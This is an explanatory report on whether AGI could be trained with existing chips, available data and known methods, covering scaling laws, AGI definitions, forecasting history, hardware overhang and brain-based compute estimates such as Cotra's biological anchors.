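# Could AGI be trained with existing hardware, available data and known methods?

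## The scenario and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. In one scenario, a developer trains AGI using existing chips, available data and known methods. No serious obstacle, such as a shortage of electricity, a law or a missing scientific idea, stops the developer.

The scenario raises three questions. Is it plausible, given what current systems can and cannot do? What would have to be true of computation, data and methods for it to happen? And what would it mean for the speed of events, for governments that hope to slow AI by controlling chips, and for the safety of the resulting system? Much depends on whether "existing" hardware means only the chips now in data centres or also those that factories will make over the next few years. The main rival view is that AGI requires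 a discovery that nobody has yet made, in which case more chips alone would not bring it much closer.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. In 2026, most are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text, and often images, and produce text. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions. Its output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random.

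In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs text through the network in small pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. At every point the network predicts the next token, a program measures the error, and an optimisation algorithm shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network comes to encode rules of grammar and facts about chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone entering them. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is a poor assistant.

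Reinforcement learning makes the model useful. At first, human raters compared the model's outputs, and developers adjusted it towards what the raters preferred. Since 2024 developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model receives a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematical puzzle or code that must pass a test. It writes out a chain of reasoning, and the developer adjusts it to make chains that reach correct answers more likely. The correct chains can also serve as new training data. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, explains why this took so long to work. Before 2023 single steps of reasoning were so unreliable that long chains went wrong, and a model that never reaches the right answer gives the developer nothing to reinforce. The article estimates that reinforcement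 learning now uses more than half of training compute, up from a tiny fraction in 2024. Its compute can therefore now grow only about as fast as the total.

Finally, the developer puts the model to use, usually with tools. Scaffolding, the software around the model, gives it a memory, a web browser or a place to run code, and feeds the results of each action back in until the task is finished. This kind of system is called an agent. Small gains in reliability at each step greatly improve an agent's chance of finishing a long task. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time. Users can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which takes more computation and often gives a better result.

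### Counting the computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 2.5 × 1.2. Nvidia's H100, a chip that analysts use as a reference, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision.

Training compute is the total FLOP that go into producing a model before anyone uses it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave the usual estimate. Running a token through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced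 it, put its training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, in line with this formula. A single H100 running at its full rate would take ten years to do that much computation.

The rule is still standard. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies it to recent open models, counting only the active parameters in models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Its figures also show that a model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, took about five times the training compute of GPT-3 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The rule covers pretraining, and reinforcement learning adds the compute for all the attempts that the model generates.

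Inference means running the trained model. It needs only two FLOP per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An H100 running at its full rate would do that in a third of a second, though real chips run slower. The FLOP used to train GPT-3 once could generate about 900 billion tokens with it. Whoever has the chips to train a large model can therefore run many copies of it.

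A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as computation, model size and data grow. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law in each of the three factors, as long as the other two were not bottlenecks. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. For compute, the exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute, well spent, cuts the loss by about 11%. These returns diminish steeply, but scaling laws were attractive because their regularity let a developer estimate a large model's loss from small ones before paying to train it.

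Scaling laws have limits that matter for the scenario. No agreed theory explains them, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists the reason for the power law as an open question. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Loss is also an average over all text, so nobody can tell from it when a model will be able to run a laboratory or a legal case. 80,000 Hours instead compares compute directly with benchmark scores and finds a similarly steady climb, but how much this shows depends on what the benchmarks leave out.

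Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. If the methods of 2026 need a ninth of the computation that the methods of 2024 needed for the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 counts as 9 × 10²⁶ in 2024 terms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an extended scaling law to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that progress in pretraining alone halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold gain a year. 80,000 Hours multiplies a threefold gain by fourfold annual growth in training compute to get twelvefold annual growth in effective compute.

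Efficiency has improved less steadily than the threefold yearly figure implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain at 2023 scales (on a logarithmic scale) to the replacement of an older network design, the LSTM, by the transformer, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. For small training runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may have been only twentyfold, whereas halving the compute needed every eight months for ten years would give a gain of more than 30,000-fold. If these findings are right, efficiency improves in rare jumps that help mainly at large scale, and a forecast limited to known methods cannot simply include another threefold gain every year.

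### Three definitions of AGI

Forecasters disagree about AGI partly because they use the term for different things. The lowest bar in wide use comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* set four conditions, each of which a typical college-educated person could meet:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human in conversation;
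- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader resolves by common sense;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play.

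One unified system has to do all four. The question has been open since January 2020 and now has the more modest title *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020).

On this definition the scenario has nearly come true. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at once, then picked which one was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been told to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. In February 2026 the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, with only the Atari game left, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Games no longer look like a fundamental obstacle either. 80,000 Hours notes that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, has finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours using only visual data.

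Mollick's count is generous in crediting three different models, since Metaculus requires a single one. Five minutes of chat is also short, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest of the four conditions because it is the only one in which somebody tries to make the system fail. Systems may fall slightly short of the conditions for these reasons, but the larger problem is that meeting them would prove rather little. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that even Metaculus's stricter question on general AI, which also involves robotics, leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, as the weaker question does, so a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

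*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the most demanding of the three definitions. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation, so falling short in a single occupation would be enough to miss the definition. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. It is far from settled whether existing hardware, available data and known methods could produce such a system. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models of September 2026 reached only about three hours on METR's software tasks at 80% reliability. They do worse on messy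 work without clear criteria for success, and many professional jobs consist of projects that run for weeks or years.

80,000 Hours' own definition falls in between, describing a system "capable of doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans". This report uses AGI in nearly the same sense, to mean a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. It need not outperform the top tenth of every profession, control a robot or be cheap. But it must handle long and ill-defined work, which the Metaculus conditions don't require, so the scenario is still open on this definition too.

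People disagree about whether AGI already exists. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, rejected that claim in January 2026.

### How the idea became a serious forecast

The scaling laws were published in January 2020, and another paper that year extended them to images, video and mathematics. GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, was much the same kind of system as its predecessor GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion and 570 gigabytes of training text instead of 40. Yet it could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a meeting about GPT-3,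 records that participants found it remarkable that this ability came from scale alone.

The machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan recorded how such results changed his forecast. In August 2020 he weighed the hypothesis that scaling is enough for AGI against the hypothesis that it will hit its limits short of AGI and the field will need ideas far from current methods. He doubted the first but made himself argue for it by describing how it might come true. Somebody builds a popular product on a large model, the revenue pays for larger models, and research narrows to the methods that scale. He judged that too many things had to go right. In 2024 he returned to the exercise and wrote, "And then everything I thought was unlikely came true." He now credited 80% of progress to compute and 20% to ideas, compared with 65% and 35% in 2020. He moved the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance from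 2035 to 2028, but kept his 50% date at 2045 because he still thought AGI would take a long while if scaling stopped.

GPT-4 did much to change minds in 2023. GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, while GPT-4 beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4 used about 300,000 times as much effective compute as GPT-2. It also notes that in 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could get this right with some consistency. One failed prediction proves little about AGI, but it shows how hard it is to predict which abilities scaling won't produce.

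In 2024 many observers thought that progress was slowing, because larger pretraining runs seemed to bring smaller gains. Then OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to an existing model, GPT-4o, and obtained o1, the first of the reasoning models. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer, while o1 scored 70%, about level with the experts. The Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of the results in January 2025 with a simple version of the method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits these techniques, alongside larger models, with the past year's gains, especially in mathematics, coding and science. This history supports the scenario because a change in training got much better results from existing chips and an existing base model. It also counts against the scenario, because somebody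 had to make that change work, and a forecaster in 2022 who considered only the methods then in use would have missed it.

By autumn 2026 the best models had passed the top of METR's scale, completing software tasks that take people more than 16 hours about half the time. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement claimed 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and attributed the model to work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". These methods were already in use in 2024, although a product announcement is weak evidence of what the company did. OpenAI also claimed 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, when the model could carry its earlier reasoning forward, it needed fewer actions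 than the typical human player on 96% of levels.

80,000 Hours considers AGI by 2030 a serious possibility, but it also presents what it regards as the strongest argument against that timeline. On this argument, AI may well become superhuman at mathematics, coding and other work that can be checked quickly and clearly, yet remain poor at everything else, because reinforcement learning gets little feedback when nobody can tell for months whether a decision was right. Most knowledge work involves many such decisions. 80,000 Hours replies that agents are also improving at messier tasks, though from a lower starting point.

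## What counts as existing hardware, available data and a major obstacle

People who argue about the scenario often interpret it differently. Under the strict reading, a developer has only chips already installed, data already collected and methods already published or in use. Under the trend reading, the developer has today's kinds of chips, data and methods, and the industry keeps expanding and refining them at roughly current rates.

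| Condition | Strict reading | Trend reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips running in data centres in autumn 2026 | Also more chips of the same designs, and successors that improve at the usual pace |
| Data | Text, images and other records that somebody has already collected | Also whatever people and models can produce with present means |
| Methods | Published or in use in autumn 2026 | Also the refinements that ordinary development brings |
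| No major obstacle | No missing idea, and no law or event that stops the training run | Also no limit on electricity, chip production or money that ends the expansion |

Both readings need a cut-off date, or "existing" hardware would include new chips every month. The strict reading also needs a limit on the length of the training run, because a fixed stock of chips can do almost any amount of computation given enough time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at full rate does about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days and about 3 × 10²⁸ in ten years. A year is a reasonable limit, because few developers would tie up their chips for longer while rivals installed better ones.

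The trend reading needs a limit on how far to extend the trend. 80,000 Hours writes that extrapolating existing trends by one to five years could lead to AGI, and five years is already a generous limit. At the growth rates 80,000 Hours uses, training compute would grow about 1,000-fold in five years and effective compute about 250,000-fold. That is nearly the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The effective compute figure includes a factor of about 240 from algorithmic efficiency tripling every year, which may not happen. Even so, a reader could confidently reject the strict reading and still take the trend reading seriously.

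### Major obstacles

An obstacle is major if a developer can't overcome it with money and ordinary engineering within the period. A missing scientific idea counts, as does a physical or economic limit, such as a lasting shortage of electricity or a training run that costs more than any company or government will pay. A late grid connection that delays a data centre by six months does not count. Outside events such as a war, a financial crash or a new law can also stop the work.

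An event can be a major obstacle under one reading but not the other. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips, would end the expansion that the trend reading assumes. Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, so AGI could still be trained under the strict reading. A crash would cut off the money for new data centres, but capacity in the old ones might become cheaper to rent. An effective worldwide ban on large training runs would prevent AGI from being trained under either reading. Fewer outside events threaten the strict reading, but it requires the methods of 2026 to succeed with far less computation.

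A missing idea is the hardest obstacle to assess in advance. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building AI far beyond human ability, says that minor adjustments to current techniques may be enough, or that the field may need another insight like the one it credits for AlexNet. AlexNet was the 2012 image-recognition network that started the present era of AI. Judging between these possibilities requires a way to tell an insight from an adjustment.

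### A test for a breakthrough

One usable test for telling a refinement from a breakthrough is whether laboratories could have scheduled the advance. It is a refinement if, a year or two beforehand, somebody could have described the method in enough detail for a competent team to start building it, and ordinary work, with more staff, more computation and a lot of debugging, would then have got it running. It is a breakthrough if nobody could have written that description. A goal such as "give the model a lasting memory" doesn't count as a description, because laboratories can't schedule the work until somebody proposes how to do it.

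The distinction matters because money speeds up the two kinds of work very differently. The philosopher and futurist Anders Sandberg, in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), argued that new algorithms are rare and depend on insights and experiments that have to happen in sequence. He thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working for ten. He noted that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence.

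Advances look obvious in hindsight, so evidence on whether one was a refinement should come from papers, plans and failed attempts that predate it. The test should also apply to the method, not to the abilities it produces. OpenAI could schedule the GPT-3 training run and estimate its loss from smaller models, but it could not have scheduled the model's new abilities. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted those abilities quantitatively. GPT-3 was still a refinement, because no part of the method was missing. An AGI that emerged unexpectedly from an ordinary training run would satisfy the scenario for the same reason.

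The test classes AlexNet as a refinement, even though it changed the whole field. *If Anyone Builds It* treats AlexNet as an architectural insight, but Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, one of its three creators, as saying "The ideas were all there". The field had lacked labelled data, computation and the conviction that the combination would work. The test classes the transformer as a breakthrough, because no laboratory in 2015 could have planned for a language network built around attention alone, the mechanism by which each token draws directly on other tokens. Yet Gwern thinks that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, though less efficiently. A breakthrough may therefore only provide a more efficient way to do something that known methods could have done anyway.

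### Five hard cases

The next generation of the same chip family counts as existing hardware under the trend reading but not under the strict one. Nobody has installed it yet, but manufacturers plan such generations years ahead, and developers can reuse most of their software. If a forecast depended on a hundredfold gain from a single generation, that chip would not count under the trend reading either, because such a gain would break the trend whatever the manufacturer called the chip.

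Problems that models write and check are harder to classify. A model's attempts at existing problems are also new text, but they must count as part of a known method, or the strict reading would exclude reinforcement learning. New problems do more, because they widen what the model can learn, and people disagree about how much models can learn from model-made material. Irpan admits that his case for continued scaling relies heavily on such material. He recalls that OpenAI once valued self-play, in which agents improve by competing against copies of themselves, as a way to turn computation into data. It worked only in game-like settings with clear rewards and quick resets. Counting model-written problems as data already collected would mean assuming that this limit no longer applies, so they count only under the trend reading.

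Recordings of people at work, made to order, also count as available data only under the trend reading. They don't exist yet, but a company with enough money can commission them. Developers already buy other data this way, and Irpan mentions an Adobe advertisement for 500 to 1,000 photographs of bananas in real-life situations. Cost could still be a problem, because returns to more data diminish so steeply that Irpan doubted collection by hand would be enough. If AGI needed more recorded work than anybody could afford, the recordings would still be the right kind of data, but their price would be a major obstacle.

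Few forecasters had allowed for the reasoning training of 2024, and it looks like a breakthrough to people who remember that. Irpan, writing before o1 appeared, did not know whether the base models of the time were good enough to support a search through possible answers, but he thought the idea was very obvious. In late 2023, amid rumours about an OpenAI method called Q*, Yann LeCun had pointed out that practically every laboratory had looked into combining language models with search. Irpan agreed, because DeepMind had already combined a neural network with search to play Go. In December 2014 it published evidence that a neural network could evaluate moves, and within a year it had added tree search to build AlphaGo.

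Searching through many possible answers and training a model to write longer chains of reasoning are different methods, but both involve spending more computation on an answer and then training the model on what worked. DeepSeek's quick reproduction of the results with a simple version of the method also suggests that the laboratories didn't need a rare insight. Reasoning training was therefore a refinement, though a laboratory that had scheduled it in 2022 could easily have got the date wrong. It would have passed only the trend reading then, but it passes both readings now that developers use it routinely.

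Finally, suppose that an AI system discovers a new method and a developer uses it to train AGI. A laboratory can schedule automated research or hire more scientists, but neither guarantees a discovery. If the system finds only faster code or better settings, the advance is a refinement and the trend reading holds. If AGI required the discovery and nobody could have described the method beforehand, then known methods were not enough on either reading.

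*If Anyone Builds It* instead counts a path as free of real obstacles if current techniques lead to AIs that build slightly smarter AIs, and so on upwards. That definition is useful for someone who wants to know whether humans still have a discovery to make. But the claim that known methods can produce AGI is stronger than the claim that they can produce a system able to find better methods. This distinction doesn't matter if the AI is already AGI when it makes its discovery, because known methods will already have produced AGI.

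### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known statement of the scaling hypothesis is Gwern's essay. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a network design that works at any size and on many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger versions of it. More sophisticated behaviour would then emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on all its tasks.

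Gwern argues that perfect text prediction would require real understanding, because of what is left to learn as a model's predictions improve. He measures the error in bits per character of text. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits, and knowing how common each letter is reduces it to about 5. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People achieve about 0.7. The last improvements are tiny on average but hard to make. Always matching "he" and "she" to the right person improves a model's score by less than 0.02 bits, though any human reader would notice a mistake. To remove the remaining errors, the model would have to work out, for example, that ice cream in a freezer stays frozen, or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests wants.

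Gwern also gives reasons for doubt. Training might need more text than exists or models vastly larger than anyone could build, or the network might stop improving until somebody found a different design. Any of these would make the scenario false even if the hypothesis were true. For example, scaling might lead to AGI, but only at 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Gwern allows for this by placing AGI at a "(currently) unreachable scale".

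The scenario could also come true without the strong hypothesis. Gwern attributes a weaker version to DeepMind in 2020, in which researchers have to find the right algorithms piece by piece and scale up each one. If they already have all the pieces, a developer could build AGI by combining a language model with search, a memory store and several specialised networks, even though scaling up a single network would not have been enough.

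### Prosaic AI

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced the idea of prosaic AGI, meaning AGI that people build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. He wanted safety researchers to prepare for that possibility. His definition doesn't limit how much hardware or time people would need. If today's methods produced AGI in 2070, on computers a billion times more powerful than those of 2026, the AGI would be prosaic but would not fulfil the scenario in this report, which requires existing hardware.

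It is harder to construct a case in which the scenario comes true but the AGI is not prosaic, since AGI from known methods is prosaic almost by definition. However, Christiano's original description of prosaic AGI also required that it reveal no fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence. If a developer trained AGI by known methods and researchers then found an algorithm inside the network that nobody had imagined, the scenario would have come true, but the AGI would not fit his description.

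Issawiki's *Prosaic AI* offers a looser interpretation, in which humans make no conceptual breakthrough before AGI but an AI might. It contrasts this with the "no secret sauce" hypothesis, in which neither humans nor AIs make one. Under the looser interpretation, the AGI with the unexpected algorithm still counts as prosaic, and it becomes very hard to find a case in which the scenario holds and prosaic AI fails.

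### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang occurs when chips sufficient for a capability exist before the method that would use them. The idea comes from Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). It responded to researchers such as Hans Moravec, who had argued that human-level AI would follow within about two decades once processors matching the human brain became cheap. The paper considers what would happen if the software took much longer. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so whoever wrote the software could immediately run many copies of it, or very fast ones.

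AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) uses "hardware overhang" for a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the book's points is that the overhang is likely to be larger the more hardware improves before machine intelligence arrives.

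Later writers have used the term more broadly. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post, reports that its author's friends most often took it to mean that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post suggests saying instead that there is an overhang to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, prompted by GPT-3 in 2020, Jones used the term to mean that the world has been able to build transformative AI for quite some time without anyone realising it.

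An overhang can exist even if the scenario is false. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects AGI to come from a brain-like kind of machine learning that nobody has invented yet. If he is right and today's chips would be enough to train it, there is an overhang, but the scenario is false because the method is missing. If instead the methods are ready first and a developer trains AGI as soon as factories have made enough chips, the scenario is true on the trend reading, but there is no overhang in the original sense. There could still be one in AI Impacts' sense, since chips that are barely enough to train a system may be able to run many copies of it.

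The strict reading implies an overhang of the kind Jones described. If the chips, data and methods of autumn 2026 are enough, then the world can already train AGI and has not done so. A comment in *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives a reason for scepticism. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, it would be surprising if an AI project weren't already using a lot of it. The same doubt applies to methods, since companies now spend so much looking for better ways to use their chips. Still, perhaps nobody has yet combined the right hardware, data and methods at full scale. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger within months, and larger models did prove far more capable, but GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. Developers can therefore leave a large improvement unused for a few years, but the strict reading requires that the one they have left unused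 is large enough to reach AGI.

### Short timelines

Having short timelines means expecting AGI soon, usually within about ten years, regardless of how it comes about. If known methods stalled in 2027, somebody had a new idea in 2028 and AGI followed in 2030, short timelines would be right even though the scenario was wrong. *If Anyone Builds It* considers something like this quite possible, because the field has a good record of overcoming obstacles and employs far more researchers than it did in 2012.

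The scenario could also come true late. Companies might find narrow AI products so profitable that none attempts AGI for twenty years, and then one trains it with 2026 methods on chips no better than those of 2026. This would satisfy the strict reading, which limits the hardware, data, methods and length of the training run, but not when it starts. Competition between developers makes such a delay unlikely, so in practice evidence for the scenario is also evidence for short timelines. A forecast of short timelines is much weaker evidence for the scenario, because the forecaster may be expecting a breakthrough.

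## How much computation AGI might need

Nobody has trained AGI, so the computation it needs can only be estimated. Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to do what the human brain does, since the brain is their only example of general intelligence. Others extrapolate from existing models. The estimates range from about 10²⁴ FLOP, which Google had exceeded by 2022, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, which is far beyond what existing hardware can do.

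### Matching the brain's processing

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) summarises the best-known estimate of the brain's processing, which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He looked mainly at signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons, and an electrical spike reaches each one roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each spike, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the rate of one H100, was more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at less than 10%.

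Carlsmith checked this range against other evidence, none of it strong. An image-recognition network that handles ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs around 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to a whole brain, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does similar work and how much more computation human accuracy would take. His high-end guesses gave 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's output were higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith cautioned readers against putting much weight on any of these numbers. They are also estimates of how much computation would be enough with the right software, and less might be enough.

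Steven Byrnes thinks that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is already a very conservative upper bound. He prefers the low end of Carlsmith's figures for synapses and spikes, and he doubts that a spike needs more than one FLOP, because what a neuron does with it may be little more than simple logic. He also expects programmers who understand the brain's learning method to write it directly in code instead of simulating neurons. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he compares simulation with multiplying two numbers on a laptop by modelling every transistor in a pocket calculator, when the laptop could multiply them directly. Similarly, one line of code for a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. But nobody has found the brain's learning method yet, so his argument doesn't show that so little computation would be enough for a large language model.

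Both estimates count only arithmetic, but memory may be the tighter limit. According to Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, a single AI chip of 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would take up 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The chips would also have to fetch the synapse values from memory each time they used them, and would spend much of their time waiting. A brain avoids this wait because each synapse both stores its connection strength and does the calculation.

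Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less information than its number of synapses suggests, perhaps 10 to 100 gigabytes, because language models hold much of the same knowledge compactly. Even if Cannell is right, memory is a bigger problem for running one AGI on a home computer than for training one in a data centre. Cannell notes that 1,000 chips holding the network could run 1,000 copies at once, because each number fetched from memory can be used for every copy. Developers get the same benefit in training by processing many examples together.

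A more serious problem may be that Byrnes's estimate allows too little computation for learning. The researcher David Dalrymple thinks modeling the chemical processes that change synapses would take about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, compared with about one on Byrnes's view. Dalrymple's figure would put the whole brain at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range.

### A human lifetime of computation

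The brain's processing rate is a guide to how much computation an AGI would need to run. The simplest way to estimate the computation needed for training is to treat growing up as a training run. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP by adulthood. In 2019 that much computation cost about $10 million.

Ajeya Cotra used this calculation in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, her 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. She defined TAI, or transformative AI, as a system that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. She multiplied the 10²⁴ FLOP by an inefficiency factor, a range of values centred on 1,000, which raised the central estimate to 10²⁷ FLOP.

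She had two main reasons for the factor. First, many neural networks already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Second, human technology is generally less efficient than nature. Artefacts tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and they take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

Byrnes objects that the comparison with nature counts the same inefficiency twice. By his figures, a computer doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would draw about 200 kilowatts, while a brain runs on 20 watts, so an estimate in FLOP already accounts for computers being ten thousand times less energy-efficient. He would put the factor well below 1. But he assumes that the machine learns from as few examples as a person does. Cotra was asking about networks like those of 2020, which need more, so a factor well above 1 suits known methods better, although 1,000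 is only a guess.

### Cotra's larger anchors

Cotra herself put little weight on the lifetime estimate. If it were right, there was a substantial chance that DeepMind could have trained transformative AI in 2019 with no more computation than it spent on AlphaStar, a system that played the video game *StarCraft II* and took about 10²³ FLOP. Several companies could have afforded far larger runs, and none had produced such a system. She therefore added other comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), a summary by a research group that studies trends in AI, gives these medians and weights:

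| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about what a brain does by age 32, adjusted for inefficiency | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing rate has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
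| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network learns from weeks to decades at a time | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The lifetime median is higher than 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out the lowest values, which past training runs had already shown to be too low. The remaining 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low. All the figures assume 2020 methods.

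The three neural network anchors carry most of the weight. They combine the brain's processing rate with measurements of artificial networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. GPT-3 uses about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP to process that much text, some 600 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would roughly match the brain in FLOP per subjective second. She then estimated the model's number of parameters from the usual ratio of computation to parameters in neural networks, and used scaling laws to find how many data points a network of that size needs.

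The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback comes almost at once when a model is trained to predict the next word, but might take years when it is trained to run a company. Cotra considered values from one second to 10⁹ seconds, so this term alone can change the estimate a billionfold, and she called it her largest source of uncertainty.

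The evolution anchor treats natural selection as a search for a brain that works. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the processing power of a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Over about 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP, which implies about 10,000 FLOP/s per worm. This looks like a safe upper limit, since evolution produced intelligence without any understanding of it. But the total covers only the animals' nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a forum post, points out that a simulation would also need an environment. One reply to the post suggests that shortcuts could reduce the computation needed for the simulation by a factor of a million.

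In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) no longer required a transformative system to handle nearly all remote work, because a system that automated most AI research could quickly lead to one that did. Such a system might be smaller, and it might not need to master new skills from few examples, so short training horizons looked more plausible to her. She moved the date by which she gave transformative AI a 50% chance from 2050 to 2040.

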